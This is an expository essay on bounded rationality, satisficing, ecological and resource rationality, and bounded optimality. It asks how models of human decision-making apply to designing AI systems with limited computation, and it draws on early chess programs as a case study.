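# Can models of human rationality guide the design of AI systems with limited computation?

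## Human models of rationality and the limits that people and machines face

Bounded rationality is Herbert Simon's view that a definition of rational choice must take into account the limits on an agent's knowledge, time and computation. Simon, an American economist, psychologist and computer scientist, developed it in the 1950s as an alternative to the economics of his day, whose "economic man" always finds the best option open to him. Later researchers built several theories on the idea, most of which deal with heuristics, decision rules that ignore some of the information or skip some of the computation. A shopper who picks the only brand she recognises, without comparing prices or ingredients, is using a heuristic. The theories are meant to explain when such rules work well.

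AI systems also have to make decisions with limited resources. A delivery robot has limited battery power, a chess program has limited time, and a language model costs its owner money for every word it writes. People have always had to decide with too little time and knowledge, so their methods look like a promising source of designs for AI. How well those methods suit a machine depends partly on how closely its limits resemble a person's.

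### The standard that no agent can meet

The usual standard for a rational choice is expected utility. For each action a, the agent lists the possible outcomes o, gives each a utility u(o), which is a number for how good the outcome would be, and estimates the probability p(o | a) that the action leads to it. The expected utility of the action is the sum over all the outcomes:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

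A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two bets. In the first, an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning 20 is worth 5 euros on average. In the second, the chance of losing rises to two thirds and the average falls to zero, so an agent who values every euro alike takes the first bet.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, which gave that standard much of its authority. The agent must be able to rank any two options and must never rank options in a circle. No option may be infinitely better than another, and mixing each of two options with the same third one must not reverse their order.

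The values in the sum are hard to find outside simple bets. Simon wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that the standard makes "severe demands" on the chooser, who has to know every possible outcome exactly and how likely each one is. He found no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity.

The agent also has to know everything that follows logically from what it already knows. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, recognized that someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate that digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Even the weaker requirement that an agent's beliefs not contradict one another is out of reach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells an example by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak,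 in which a person with 140 logically independent beliefs would have 2^140 combinations of true and false to check. An ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years for the job. Better hardware hardly helps, because every extra belief doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more beliefs in the same time.

Reasoning with probabilities faces similar computational limits. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) reviews results on Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities using evidence. In 1990 Cooper showed that exact inference is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which compactly represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another. NP-hard means, roughly, that no known method is fast on every case. Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that finding an approximate answer can also be hard. These results concern the worst case,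 and inference is easy in many practical networks. Still, they suggest that designers are unlikely to build a general-purpose machine that always finds the ideal answer quickly.

Physics also limits computation. Erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, a result known as Landauer's principle, which physicists have extended to computation in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that all rationality is bounded. This is true, but it doesn't establish how tight the bound is. Present-day chips use far more energy than the physical minimum, and in practice the cost of electricity constrains their owners.

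### Simon's proposal

Simon responded in a 1955 paper by seeking a new definition of rational behaviour, one that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have in the environments where they live. He wrote of "limited" rationality in that paper, and the term "bounded rationality" followed in 1957.

Simon's main simplification is to have the agent sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of giving each one its own utility. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. This threshold is the seller's aspiration level, and Simon later called the procedure satisficing. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not, so a seller who starts with an unrealistic price eventually lowers it. The seller never needs a list of all future offers or their probabilities.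 Simon tried the approach on two chess positions, looking for a good move rather than the best one, and estimated that it cut about 10^24 possible lines of play to fewer than 100.

Simon warned in the paper that the approximations organisms use may not be the best ones, even for a mind of their capacity. People's use of a rule is therefore a reason for AI designers to study it, but not proof that it is good. He also separated the question of how to act within given limits from that of how to enlarge one's capabilities. An engineer can often buy a faster computer, while a person choosing a house this month has to work with more or less the brain she has.

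In 1990 Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task environment and the computational capability of the actor. Both are needed to explain the behaviour. His earlier example of an ant crossing a beach makes the same point. The ant's winding path looks like the product of a complicated plan, but a few simple rules for getting round obstacles would produce it, because the complexity comes from the pebbles and puddles. An engineer who copies the ant's rules therefore still has to check whether the machine's environment is similar enough to the beach for them to work.

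Simon applied the image of the scissors to "all physical symbol systems", a class that includes computers. A draft that Simon (1953) wrote for the RAND Corporation, with the same title as the 1955 paper, offered a model for "organisms of limited computational ability". He ended the 1955 version by suggesting that a survey of definitions of rationality might guide the design of computers, which he thought brilliant in some parts of intelligence and "moronic" in others. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he wrote about the quality of the procedure that leads to a decision, as distinct from the quality of the decision. A computer can follow a procedure as well as a person can. Simon also helped to found artificial intelligence as a field. The biographical article *Herbert A. Simon* lists a Turing Award in 1975, partly for "basic contributions to artificial intelligence",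 and the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics in 1978.

Computing has also influenced models of human thought. In a chapter on Simon, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that he and his colleague Allen Newell got the idea for their theory of the mind from the computers they used as tools. They say other psychologists accepted the theory only after getting used to working with personal computers. This conflicts with Simon's own view that discoveries start from data. If Gigerenzer and Goldstein are right, some of the ideas engineers find in models of human thought came from computing, so it would not be very surprising if those ideas worked in machines.

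### What three research programmes offer an engineer

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the heuristics and biases programme in the early 1970s. They kept probability theory and expected utility as the standard and looked for ways people systematically depart from it. In their taxi problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A cab is involved in an accident at night, and a witness says it was Blue. Tests show the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 Blue cabs Blue (80% of 15) and mistakenly call 17 Green cabs Blue (20% of 85). The chance that the cab was Blue is therefore 12 in 29, or about 41%. The most common answer among several hundred people was 80%, which ignores how rare Blue cabs are.

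This programme would give an engineer a list of errors to avoid or test for. The list now runs into the hundreds, and parts of it are disputed. In a similar problem, the neglect of base rates disappeared when participants drew the cases blindly from an urn and could see that the draw was random. In another well-known puzzle, asking about frequencies instead of probabilities cut the share of wrong answers from 77% to 27%. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) also object, in *Resource-rational analysis*, that work in this tradition often appeals to cognitive limits without specifying them. This may be the more serious problem for designers of machines, because without knowing which limit causes an error, they cannot predict whether a system with different limits will make it.

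Ecological rationality is the view that a heuristic is rational to the extent that it fits the structure of the environment where an agent uses it. Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who developed this view from the 1990s, write each heuristic as an algorithm with rules for searching, stopping and deciding. Their best-known example, take-the-best, chooses between two options using cues, which are pieces of information about an option that help to predict something unknown about it. It compares the options on the most valid cue that separates them and ignores all the others. To guess which of two cities is larger, for example, a person might check whether each has a team in the top football league. If only one does, she picks that city and stops. Tallying is an even simpler heuristic that counts the cues in favour of each option and gives every cue the same weight.

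These rules could be coded almost as they stand, but each suits some environments and not others. Take-the-best, for instance, works well when the most valid cue outweighs all the others combined, so an engineer has to find out whether the machine's task meets that condition.

Two standard objections to take-the-best also apply differently to computers. Critics point out that somebody must first rank the cues by validity, and that people ignore this step when they praise the rule for how little work it takes. The ranking is a real burden for a person, but a computer with suitable records can do it once and store the result. The other objection is that the rule saves time only for a mind that looks up cues one after another. On hardware that handles many cues in parallel, it may save no time, and the reason to use it would then have to be its accuracy.

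Resource rationality is the view that a mind is rational if it makes the best use of its limited computational resources. Lieder and Griffiths express it as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, the best heuristic h is the one that maximises

E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h]

among the heuristics that the brain in question can run. The cost includes the time and effort that one decision takes away from later ones. To take invented numbers, suppose that a careful method gives decisions worth 10 on average and costs 4 to run, while a rough rule gives decisions worth 8 and costs 1. The rough rule wins by 7 to 6.

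This approach gives engineers a problem that they still have to solve. They have to specify the programs that the machine could run, its environment and how heavily to penalize computation, and the solution may not resemble what people do at all. The approach rests on bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if it is the best one that a given machine can run in a given environment. AI researchers developed this idea before psychologists applied it to people.

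Simon's objection to theories of this kind is that optimising under constraints takes more knowledge than ordinary optimising. His house seller can easily use an acceptance price, but needs almost complete information about the offers on all later days to calculate the best one. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve this problem themselves, because for most decisions evolution and learning have already solved it and left behind a simple rule. For a machine, a designer or a training run can find the rule. The optimisation still has to be done, but it happens earlier. The reply is convincing where the same kind of decision comes up often enough to justify searching for a good rule, and much less so where each decision is new.

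Researchers have begun to apply resource rationality to AI. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes work that extends it from models of cognition to the training of language models. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) treats it as a theory of cognition "whether human or artificial" and points to its use in AI safety, where the challenge is aligning a system with people whose cognitive abilities are limited. In the safety case, the theory still describes people, and the AI system needs it to model its users.

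### Three human limits and their machine counterparts

Simon's account leaves open which limits matter most. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that much of what we regard as human intelligence is a response to people's limited time, computation and communication. Machines can partly escape each of these limits, and he would expect them to need human-like methods mainly where the limits still apply.

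People have limited time, so they have limited data to learn from. A lifetime provides well under a million hours of experience, and people have to learn some things, such as what a tiger looks like, without seeing thousands of examples. They therefore depend on inductive bias, which is anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. The amount of data available to a machine depends mostly on the budget. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, trained on many human lifetimes of simulated play. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens (units of text), which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. Researchers have often found it easier to collect more data than to design a good bias. But some fields, such as cosmology, have little data to collect, and a program that has to adapt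 to a new user must do so without making that user wait.

Human computation is limited because each person has one brain, which has to do everything. People respond by breaking problems into parts and reusing old solutions. For example, computer analysis has shown that any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest human solvers take about 50, but their methods fit into a short booklet, with easy stages such as finishing one side first. A machine can use more processors to search for the shorter solution directly. Similarly, Go experts found some of the new programs' moves alien because the moves served no recognisable subgoal, only a small expected advantage much later in the game.

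*Less is More* (2025) observes that language models seem fast only because they run on heavy parallel hardware, after training that can last for weeks. It recommends treating the brain's limits as a design principle for simple systems. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) goes further and regards compact, energy-efficient problem solving as the hallmark of human intelligence. Neither argument shows that a machine should avoid a large search when it has the resources to run one and the search gives better answers.

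People and machines differ most sharply in how they communicate. People cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they rely on language, teaching and institutions that outlast their members. A machine can pass on its data or its whole state. Griffiths points out that being destroyed need not be a bad outcome for a system that can transfer what it learned to another copy. The difference is sometimes smaller in practice, because many of today's AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps) work together by exchanging messages in ordinary language. Copies of an agent share everything learned in training, but what one copy discovers during a task may reach the others only if it writes the discovery down.

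Money can ease most of the human limits for a machine. A company can rent a thousand more processors if the result is worth the expense, whereas a person cannot add brain capacity this way. Some limits remain, because a car that has to brake cannot wait for a distant data centre, and a battery holds only so much energy. Griffiths gives the space probe as the case closest to our own, since it has little power and a slow, narrow link to Earth and must make its own decisions. He adds that most machines do not face all of these limits at once.

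Prices can still constrain AI systems tightly. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats bounded rationality as a foundation for the study of AI agents and lists runaway resource consumption among their recurring failures. Foster traces this failure to a gap in older software. An operating system can cap a program's resources or shut it down, but it cannot represent whether the program's goal is worth the resources that continuing would use. An agent that chooses its own next step needs that information, and it has to manage money, risk and its supervisors' attention as well as computation.

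Resource rationality suits machines better than people in one respect. Engineers can measure the time, energy and money a computation uses, whereas psychologists have to infer how much mental effort a person's thinking takes, though the value of a better decision is still often hard to estimate in both cases.

### A rule, a principle or a method of testing

An AI designer can borrow a specific rule, a general principle or a method of testing from the study of human decisions. Each needs different evidence, and the success of one is weak evidence for the others.

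A specific rule is a procedure that people use, or that psychologists believe they use, written as a program. Examples include take-the-best and the instructions in the Rubik's cube booklet. Differences between human and machine limits affect rules the most, because a procedure that suits a small memory may be pointless with a large one. A fair test compares a rule with the best alternative the machine could run, including methods no person could carry out, because a rule that beats human experts may still lose to an ordinary statistical program.

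A general principle, such as "Stop thinking when the likely gain no longer justifies the extra time and computation", gives a goal but no procedure. It can therefore still hold where a human rule fails. A cube solver with a fast processor doesn't need the booklet, yet its long search and the human's short list of stages may both be sensible uses of what each has available. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a theorist with enough freedom to adjust the assumed penalties for time and computation can make almost any behaviour look like the best use of resources. Lieder and Griffiths accept something close to this when they call resource rationality a methodological device and not a finished theory of cognition. For an engineer, the useful test is whether a program derived from the principle does better than one designed without it.

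Two methods of testing how well decision rules work, or where they fail, can be used on machines without assuming that a machine thinks like a person. Researchers who study ecological rationality compare a simple rule with complex ones on cases that were not used to fit any of them. Researchers who study biases write problems with a known answer, such as the taxi problem, and then vary the wording to find out what causes the mistake. A language model that answers "41%" to the taxi problem may have worked it out, or the problem may have been in its training data, since it has been in print since the 1970s. To find out which, an experimenter would at least have to change the numbers and the story.

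## How a heuristic is judged good enough

The answer of 41% to the taxi problem is right by the rules of probability, which Tversky and Kahneman took as their standard. Other psychologists judge a heuristic by how often it turns out right, or by whether better decisions would have been worth the extra thought. Computer scientists have their own measures, developed mostly without people in mind. A heuristic can do well on some of these measures and badly on others, so an engineer who borrows one needs to know how it was judged.

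### Coherence and accuracy

Work in Tversky and Kahneman's tradition mostly tests for coherence, meaning whether a person's judgments and choices are consistent with one another. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 72% chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same outcomes by the number of deaths, 78% of those asked chose the gamble. Either choice is defensible, but a preference that depends on the wording is not coherent.

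The experimenters could find this fault without knowing how well either programme would work. Coherence is therefore convenient to test, but it is a weak requirement, because someone can be coherent and wrong about nearly everything. The encyclopedia gives the example of a bread recipe with equal parts of salt and flour, which is wrong but contains no contradiction.

Gigerenzer's group instead judges a heuristic by its accuracy, speed and frugality (how little information it needs). Accuracy has to be measured on new cases because, as Gigerenzer explains in *Striking a Blow for Sanity in Theories of Rationality* (2004), a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any data, so a good fit to old cases proves little. The usual remedy is an out-of-sample test, which uses new cases from the same population. An out-of-population test, which uses cases from a different population or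 from a later period when conditions have changed, is harder to pass.

"Accuracy" still needs a definition for each task. If fewer than 3% of card payments are fraudulent, a program that approves every payment is right more than 97% of the time but catches no fraud. A bank would therefore also measure what share of the program's alarms are correct and what share of frauds it catches, and improving one usually worsens the other. The choice of measure also matters in games. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, describe a computer tournament of ten strategies for two-player games, played in 969 environments. The researchers scored each strategy on its average result against all the others, its result against the worst possible opponent, and its average standing across every mix of opponents. A strategy that gambles on the highest payoff could do well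 on the first score and badly on the second.

Coherence and accuracy can also conflict. Tversky wrote in 1969 that a method that sometimes ranks options in a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) "may prove superior" once we account for the effort of evaluating the options and the errors people make.

### The cost of thinking and the computer scientist's measures

Lieder and Griffiths's standard, which counts the time and effort of thinking against a decision, can reverse the conclusion, often reached in research on judgment, that people think too little and decide too quickly. In some experiments, participants judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as they can. Researchers can calculate how much evidence participants should collect before answering, and Lieder and Griffiths report that people collect more than that. In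 such a task, the experimenter sets how much time is worth. In other settings, someone has to estimate it, and whether people are judged to think too little or too much depends on that estimate.

Computer scientists often ask for an approximation guarantee, a proof that a method's result is never worse than some fixed fraction of the best possible one. *Learning to Order Things* (2011) gives an example in which a program ranks items, such as search results, from preferences between pairs of them. Finding the ranking that agrees best with the preferences is NP-complete. A greedy method, which builds the ranking by repeatedly adding the item that looks best next, achieves at least half the best possible agreement. This guarantee holds for every possible set of preferences, whereas a psychologist's accuracy score is an average over the cases tested.

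Worst-case running time is the longest a method can take on any input of a given size, and it is usually judged by how fast it grows with that size. Sorting 1,000 items takes roughly 10,000 steps with a method whose time grows as n log n, and about a million with one whose time grows as n². Regret measures the shortfall against the best policy over a series of decisions. If the best policy would have earned 100 points and a program earned 85, its regret is 15. A program that learns can bring its regret per decision down towards zero, while a fixed rule that is slightly worse than the best policy keeps falling short by the same average amount.

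A machine may also have to act before it has finished computing. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1988) lists several desirable properties of computation with limited resources. One is that results do not suddenly get much worse when the available time shrinks a little, and another is bounded optimality.

### Bounded optimality

Standard decision theory identifies the best act but doesn't account for the time needed to find it. In an essay for Edge, Griffiths points out that deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives the example of a chess program that is certain to find the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. Having the program choose the best computation for each move doesn't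 solve the problem, because that choice also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

They propose judging the whole program instead. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine M and a set of environments E if it is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

V is the expected utility of everything that happens when the machine runs the program in those environments, including the effects of any delay. In tournament chess, a program that searches every line to the end of the game will lose on time, so its V is low even though it would eventually find perfect moves. Only a finite number of different programs are small enough to fit in a computer's memory, and at least one of them must score best against a given set of opponents, so the standard is always attainable. A bounded-optimal program may still make a bad move occasionally, as long as no other program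 would do better overall.

Russell and Subramanian showed how the best rule depends on the time available, using a simple machine that sorts mail and has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three rules for reading addresses, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the machine always has 8 seconds, the best program runs only the 0.7 rule. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, the 0.7 rule finishes in time in only 30% of cases, so its expected quality is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 0.5 rule finishes in time in 50% of cases, which gives it an expected quality of 0.25 and makes it the better choice.

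When arrival times are uncertain, it can also help to run a quick rule first and a slower one afterwards, so that the machine has an answer ready if a letter comes early. In a simulation with about six letters a minute, the best sequence of rules beat the best single rule by about 7% on the same hardware.

The strict definition is fragile, because a slightly different chip may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there is a constant k such that, in every environment above some level of complexity n₀,

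V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

for every rival program l′. Here V* is the program's worst result in environments of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. In plain terms, the program may need a faster machine to match its rivals, but the speed-up it needs must not keep growing as the problems get harder. Computer scientists make the same allowance when they ignore constant factors in running time. If k is 4, a hardware upgrade makes up the difference, but if k is a billion, the property is of no practical use.

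Allowing for a faster machine lets one program work for many deadlines. In the mail example, such a program runs the best rule for a 1-second deadline, then the best rules for 2, 4 and 8 seconds. On a machine four times faster, it does at least as well as the program designed for the uncertain arrivals does on the original machine.

For most real tasks, nobody knows which program is bounded-optimal. Russell and Subramanian say they are not ready to name the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory. Engineers can still estimate V for the programs they have and choose the one with the highest estimate. This shows that the chosen program beats the others they have, but not that it is the best the machine could run.

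### One rule, several verdicts

Suppose a program has to say which of two cities is larger and can look up as many as nine cues. In this invented example, take-the-best gets 75 of 100 new pairs right and looks up three cues on average. A statistical formula that always uses all nine gets 77 right, and no available policy does better. Each correct answer is worth 1 point.

| Standard | Take-the-best | Nine-cue formula | Better |
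|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per 100 pairs | 75 | 77 | Formula |
| Cues used on average | 3 | 9 | Take-the-best |
| Net benefit per pair if a cue costs 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.68 | Take-the-best |
| Net benefit per pair if a cue costs 0.001 | 0.747 | 0.761 | Formula |
| Most cues that one decision can need | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| Regret per 100 pairs | 2 | 0 | Formula |

The two rows on net benefit matter most for applying findings about people to machines. The rule with the higher net benefit changes between them only because looking up a cue becomes easier. A person who has to remember or search for each fact may be right to use take-the-best, while a computer with the same facts in a database should use the formula. If the machine can run both programs, the one with the lower net benefit cannot be bounded-optimal for it. The other might be, if the machine can't run anything better.

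Take-the-best is only partly coherent. If the program knows every cue value, it ranks the cities consistently, except for ties, which it breaks at random. But it stops at the first cue that separates two cities, even when the other cues are freely available. This violates a principle named after the statistician I. J. Good, that a decision-maker should never turn down free information. The principle holds for an agent that already has definite probabilities. But a program that has to estimate each cue's importance from a few examples may become less accurate by using more cues, in which case take-the-best is more accurate despite being incoherent.

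Take-the-best has no useful approximation guarantee. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, proved that finding the best order of cues for this kind of rule is NP-complete. They also showed that no fast method is guaranteed to come within any constant factor of the best order, unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly. However, they found a greedy way of ordering the cues that provably performs better than take-the-best.

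### Why people face a norm and programs face rivals

Psychologists have often compared people with a norm such as probability theory, while engineers usually compare a program with other programs. One reason is that nobody can list all the procedures a brain could run, so it is hard to say whether a better one was available, whereas an engineer can run several programs on the same cases and keep the best one. Another is that psychologists in the biases tradition were asking whether people reason correctly, which requires a definition of "correctly", while engineers have to choose a program to install. A program that breaks the rules of probability may still be the best one available.

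The division is not complete. Gigerenzer's group runs tournaments between rules, much as engineers do. AI theorists long took perfect rationality as their ideal, although, according to Russell and Subramanian, the people who built systems often ignored the theory and relied on trial and error. Machine-learning researchers have used human performance as the norm in tasks such as recognising images, with human error rates standing in for the lowest error that any method could reach.

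People can look competent or incompetent depending on which standard a researcher picks. They seem nearly optimal at movements such as reaching for a lift button, and poor at choosing between gambles on paper. In 2013 Jarvstad and colleagues gave participants a pointing task, an arithmetic task and a choice between gambles, and controlled for differences in method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from their results that most of the gap in performance came from how researchers had scored the tasks. People do well at both movement and decision tasks by the standards usual in research on movement, but badly at both by those usual in research on decisions. A finding that people fall short of a norm is therefore weak evidence about whether a machine using their rule would perform worse than other programs.

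### Does the impossible calculation come back?

Like Simon, Gigerenzer objects to treating bounded rationality as optimisation under constraints. A used-car buyer who wants to calculate the best time to stop searching has to foresee what further search would bring, which Gigerenzer calls a new kind of omniscience. He recalls Simon saying, half in anger, that he had considered suing authors who misused his term this way.

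He also points out that in many natural situations no machine or brain can compute the optimum. A theorist then has to choose between a good heuristic for the real problem and an optimal solution to a simplified one. If the simplification is wrong, the optimal solution may do badly in practice.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that evolution and learning have usually found the heuristic in advance, so the calculation isn't needed at the moment of decision. They add that an elaborate calculation of when to stop would almost always do worse than a simple rule, because of the effort the calculation takes.

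Designers of machines can answer the charge of omniscience more exactly, because they can work with estimates. Russell and Subramanian consider a program that learns its rules from examples. If each rule is within ε of the best of its kind, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within ε_q of the true value, the finished program's value is at most ε + 2ε_q below the optimum. If both errors are 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.03. The learning methods they discuss can meet these conditions with high probability, given enough examples.

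The proof requires the machine to meet the same mix of cases in use as in training, and the paper itself calls a requirement of this kind too restrictive. Gigerenzer's objection therefore still largely applies to new problems and changing environments, where a designer has no reliable estimates to start from. It applies less to a designer who has good data on a stable task and uses the optimum as a target for the program.

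### Thinking about how long to think

Savage asked whether his theory could allow for "the cost of thinking". He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) illustrates the difficulty with a decision about how much to save for retirement this year. The choice between amounts is D0. The saver also has to choose a way of deciding, such as a rule of thumb or a detailed forecast, and adding those options gives a larger problem, D1. Choosing between ways of deciding also takes thought, which leads to D2, and so on without end.

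Some theorists accept the series and look for a point where it settles. Lipman proved that such problems can converge to a limit that includes every option at every level, but a problem of that size has little to do with the one the saver faces. The philosopher Jon Elster recommends stopping at some level and taking an option that is good enough. Thorstad replies that an act chosen without thought may not be good enough, and that setting the standard for "good enough" can itself require deliberation.

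Gigerenzer counts the regress among the problems of optimisation under constraints, but Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, argues that Gigerenzer's own fast and frugal heuristics can also lead to an endless series of decisions about how to decide. For example, someone who knows a dozen heuristics has to pick one, and may need another heuristic to do it.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress inside the machine, which doesn't have to justify its program before running it. Time that a program spends choosing how to think delays its actions, and this lowers V when acting late makes the result worse. Comparing whole programs therefore accounts for D1, D2 and all the levels above them at once. The designer still has to decide how long to look for a better program. She can stop when new versions bring little improvement, but she cannot then claim to have found the best one.

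### Do limits change what is rational?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's limits change what is rational for her or only excuse her for falling short. Ralph Wedgwood pictures ideal rationality as an angel inside the thinker's head who knows all her mental states and does any calculation she needs. By that standard, someone who answers 80% to the taxi problem has reasoned badly, though their limits may excuse them.

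In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad is inclined to say that limits on thought change what is rational, just as limits on physical action do. Nobody has to lift a five-ton boulder, and it may be foolish to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even for someone able to walk that far. He leaves room for a milder view, in which ideal and bounded rationality are two compatible ways of assessing the same person.

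Jennifer Carr objects that theorists have no principled way to choose which mental limits count when judging a heuristic. They make allowances for slowness and forgetfulness but not for overconfidence, although all three are facts about how people think. Thorstad answers that the limits that count are those of a person's cognitive architecture, the parts of the mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. The architecture includes the size of working memory but not an inflated opinion of one's driving, since the same mind could have reached a different opinion.

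A sensible rule can also lead to a poor choice. Thorstad imagines a traveller who takes the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has three stars and offers breakfast. She gets a barely adequate room after passing over an excellent one that cost $100 but was six miles away. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight wrote of such cases that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Simon calls behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, which would make the booking rational. Thorstad judges the rule and the booking separately, and concludes that the traveller was right to use the rule but booked the wrong room. Engineers may likewise keep the program that does best on average while still recording its individual mistakes.

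Thorstad's test of architecture is harder to apply to machines, because a manufacturer chooses the processor before building the product. Suppose a car runs the best braking program that its slow chip allows and still brakes too late. The program is bounded-optimal for that chip, but if a faster chip was affordable, the manufacturer chose the wrong one. Russell and Subramanian's definition takes the machine as given, so it does not test whether the chip was good enough.

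## Chess programs modelled on human players

Chess programmers can strengthen a program by improving its rules or by running it on a faster machine. In the 1950s machines were so slow that good rules seemed essential, and human masters, who calculate very little, were an obvious model. Programs also play one another, so a program that uses a human method soon faces others that don't.

### A tree too large to search

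A chess program that looks ahead searches a tree of positions, in which each legal move leads to a new position. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30. One move by each side therefore gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10^120. A machine that worked out one of these games every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position is also impractical, because there are about 10^43 positions.

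Shannon, an American mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proposed stopping the search early and scoring the positions reached. His example formula counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and for the number of moves available. The program then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. In one small example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

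Shannon described two ways of choosing which lines to examine. A type A program, now usually called full-width, searches every move to a fixed depth. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions. At one microsecond per position, a speed he thought very optimistic, this takes more than 16 minutes per move. A fixed depth also causes blunders, since the program may stop just after capturing a queen, before the search reaches the opponent's recapture.

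A type B program follows only promising moves, and it continues each line until the position is quiet, with no captures or checks pending. Shannon suggested a function to rate whether each move was worth exploring, with high ratings for checks, captures and attacks. He warned that the function should not reject moves that merely look bad. A move that leaves a piece open to capture is often strong, because taking the piece may lose the game.

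### What strong players do

Shannon's case for selection drew on the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move. In one session, the master examined 16 variations and only 44 positions.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later summarised de Groot's work in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* (Newell and Simon, 1964). They found no evidence that a player considers more than a hundred positions in an analysis of up to about 15 minutes. Players don't mention every position they consider, but Newell and Simon thought the true number could be at most twice as high. Players return to the same move several times, checking it more carefully and following it further, a habit de Groot called progressive deepening. They often judge the position at the end of a line by a single advantage, such as an open file for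 a rook, and seldom add up many factors as Shannon's formula does.

De Groot could not tell strong players from weaker ones by how many positions they examined, but he could by a test of perception. Players saw a position for three to seven seconds and then tried to reproduce it. The grandmaster made no mistakes, and weaker players were less accurate. Even the weakest players in the study were good enough for local tournaments, so the comparison doesn't cover beginners. The finding was a problem for anyone hoping to copy a master. A programmer can easily limit a search to 44 positions, but a master's 44 are useful because long experience has taught him which ones to look at.

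### Goals and acceptable moves

In 1958, Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw described a chess program that borrowed more than a short search from human play. As Rushton and Marsland (1973) explain in *Current Chess Programs*, the program had a set of goals, such as keeping the king safe and controlling the centre of the board. A preliminary routine picked the goals relevant to the position at each turn and ranked them by importance. Each goal had its own procedure for proposing moves, so the program considered a move only if one of these goals provided a reason for it.

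An analysis procedure then tested each proposed move. It followed the likely replies until the position was quiet with respect to every goal, and only then assigned a value. The program chose its move by satisficing, with a set acceptance level as the aspiration level. If a move's value exceeded that level, the program played it. If none did, it played the best move it had found.

Rushton and Marsland report that the program's designers did not complete it, so nobody knows how well it would have played. Working through the procedure by hand suggested that, at least in the opening, it would choose moves for reasons like a chess player's. Rushton and Marsland noticed that it chose its goals again at every turn, so it could not carry a plan from one move to the next. They also pointed out that its designers had not described how the preliminary routine chose the goals, although much depended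 on that choice. The program's obscurity is therefore weak evidence against goals or satisficing in general. Marsland's program, WITA, also played the first move that exceeded an acceptance value, with mixed results.

Newell and Simon describe a more successful program that borrowed more narrowly from human players. It looked for forced checkmates by first exploring the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies. In a position from a game between Edward Lasker and Thomas, it found a mate eight moves deep after examining 52 branches. The rule suits the task because a player can force mate only by leaving the opponent almost no choice, and exploring such moves first also keeps the search tree narrow. Most chess positions have no such dependable sign of a good move.

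### What a discarded move costs

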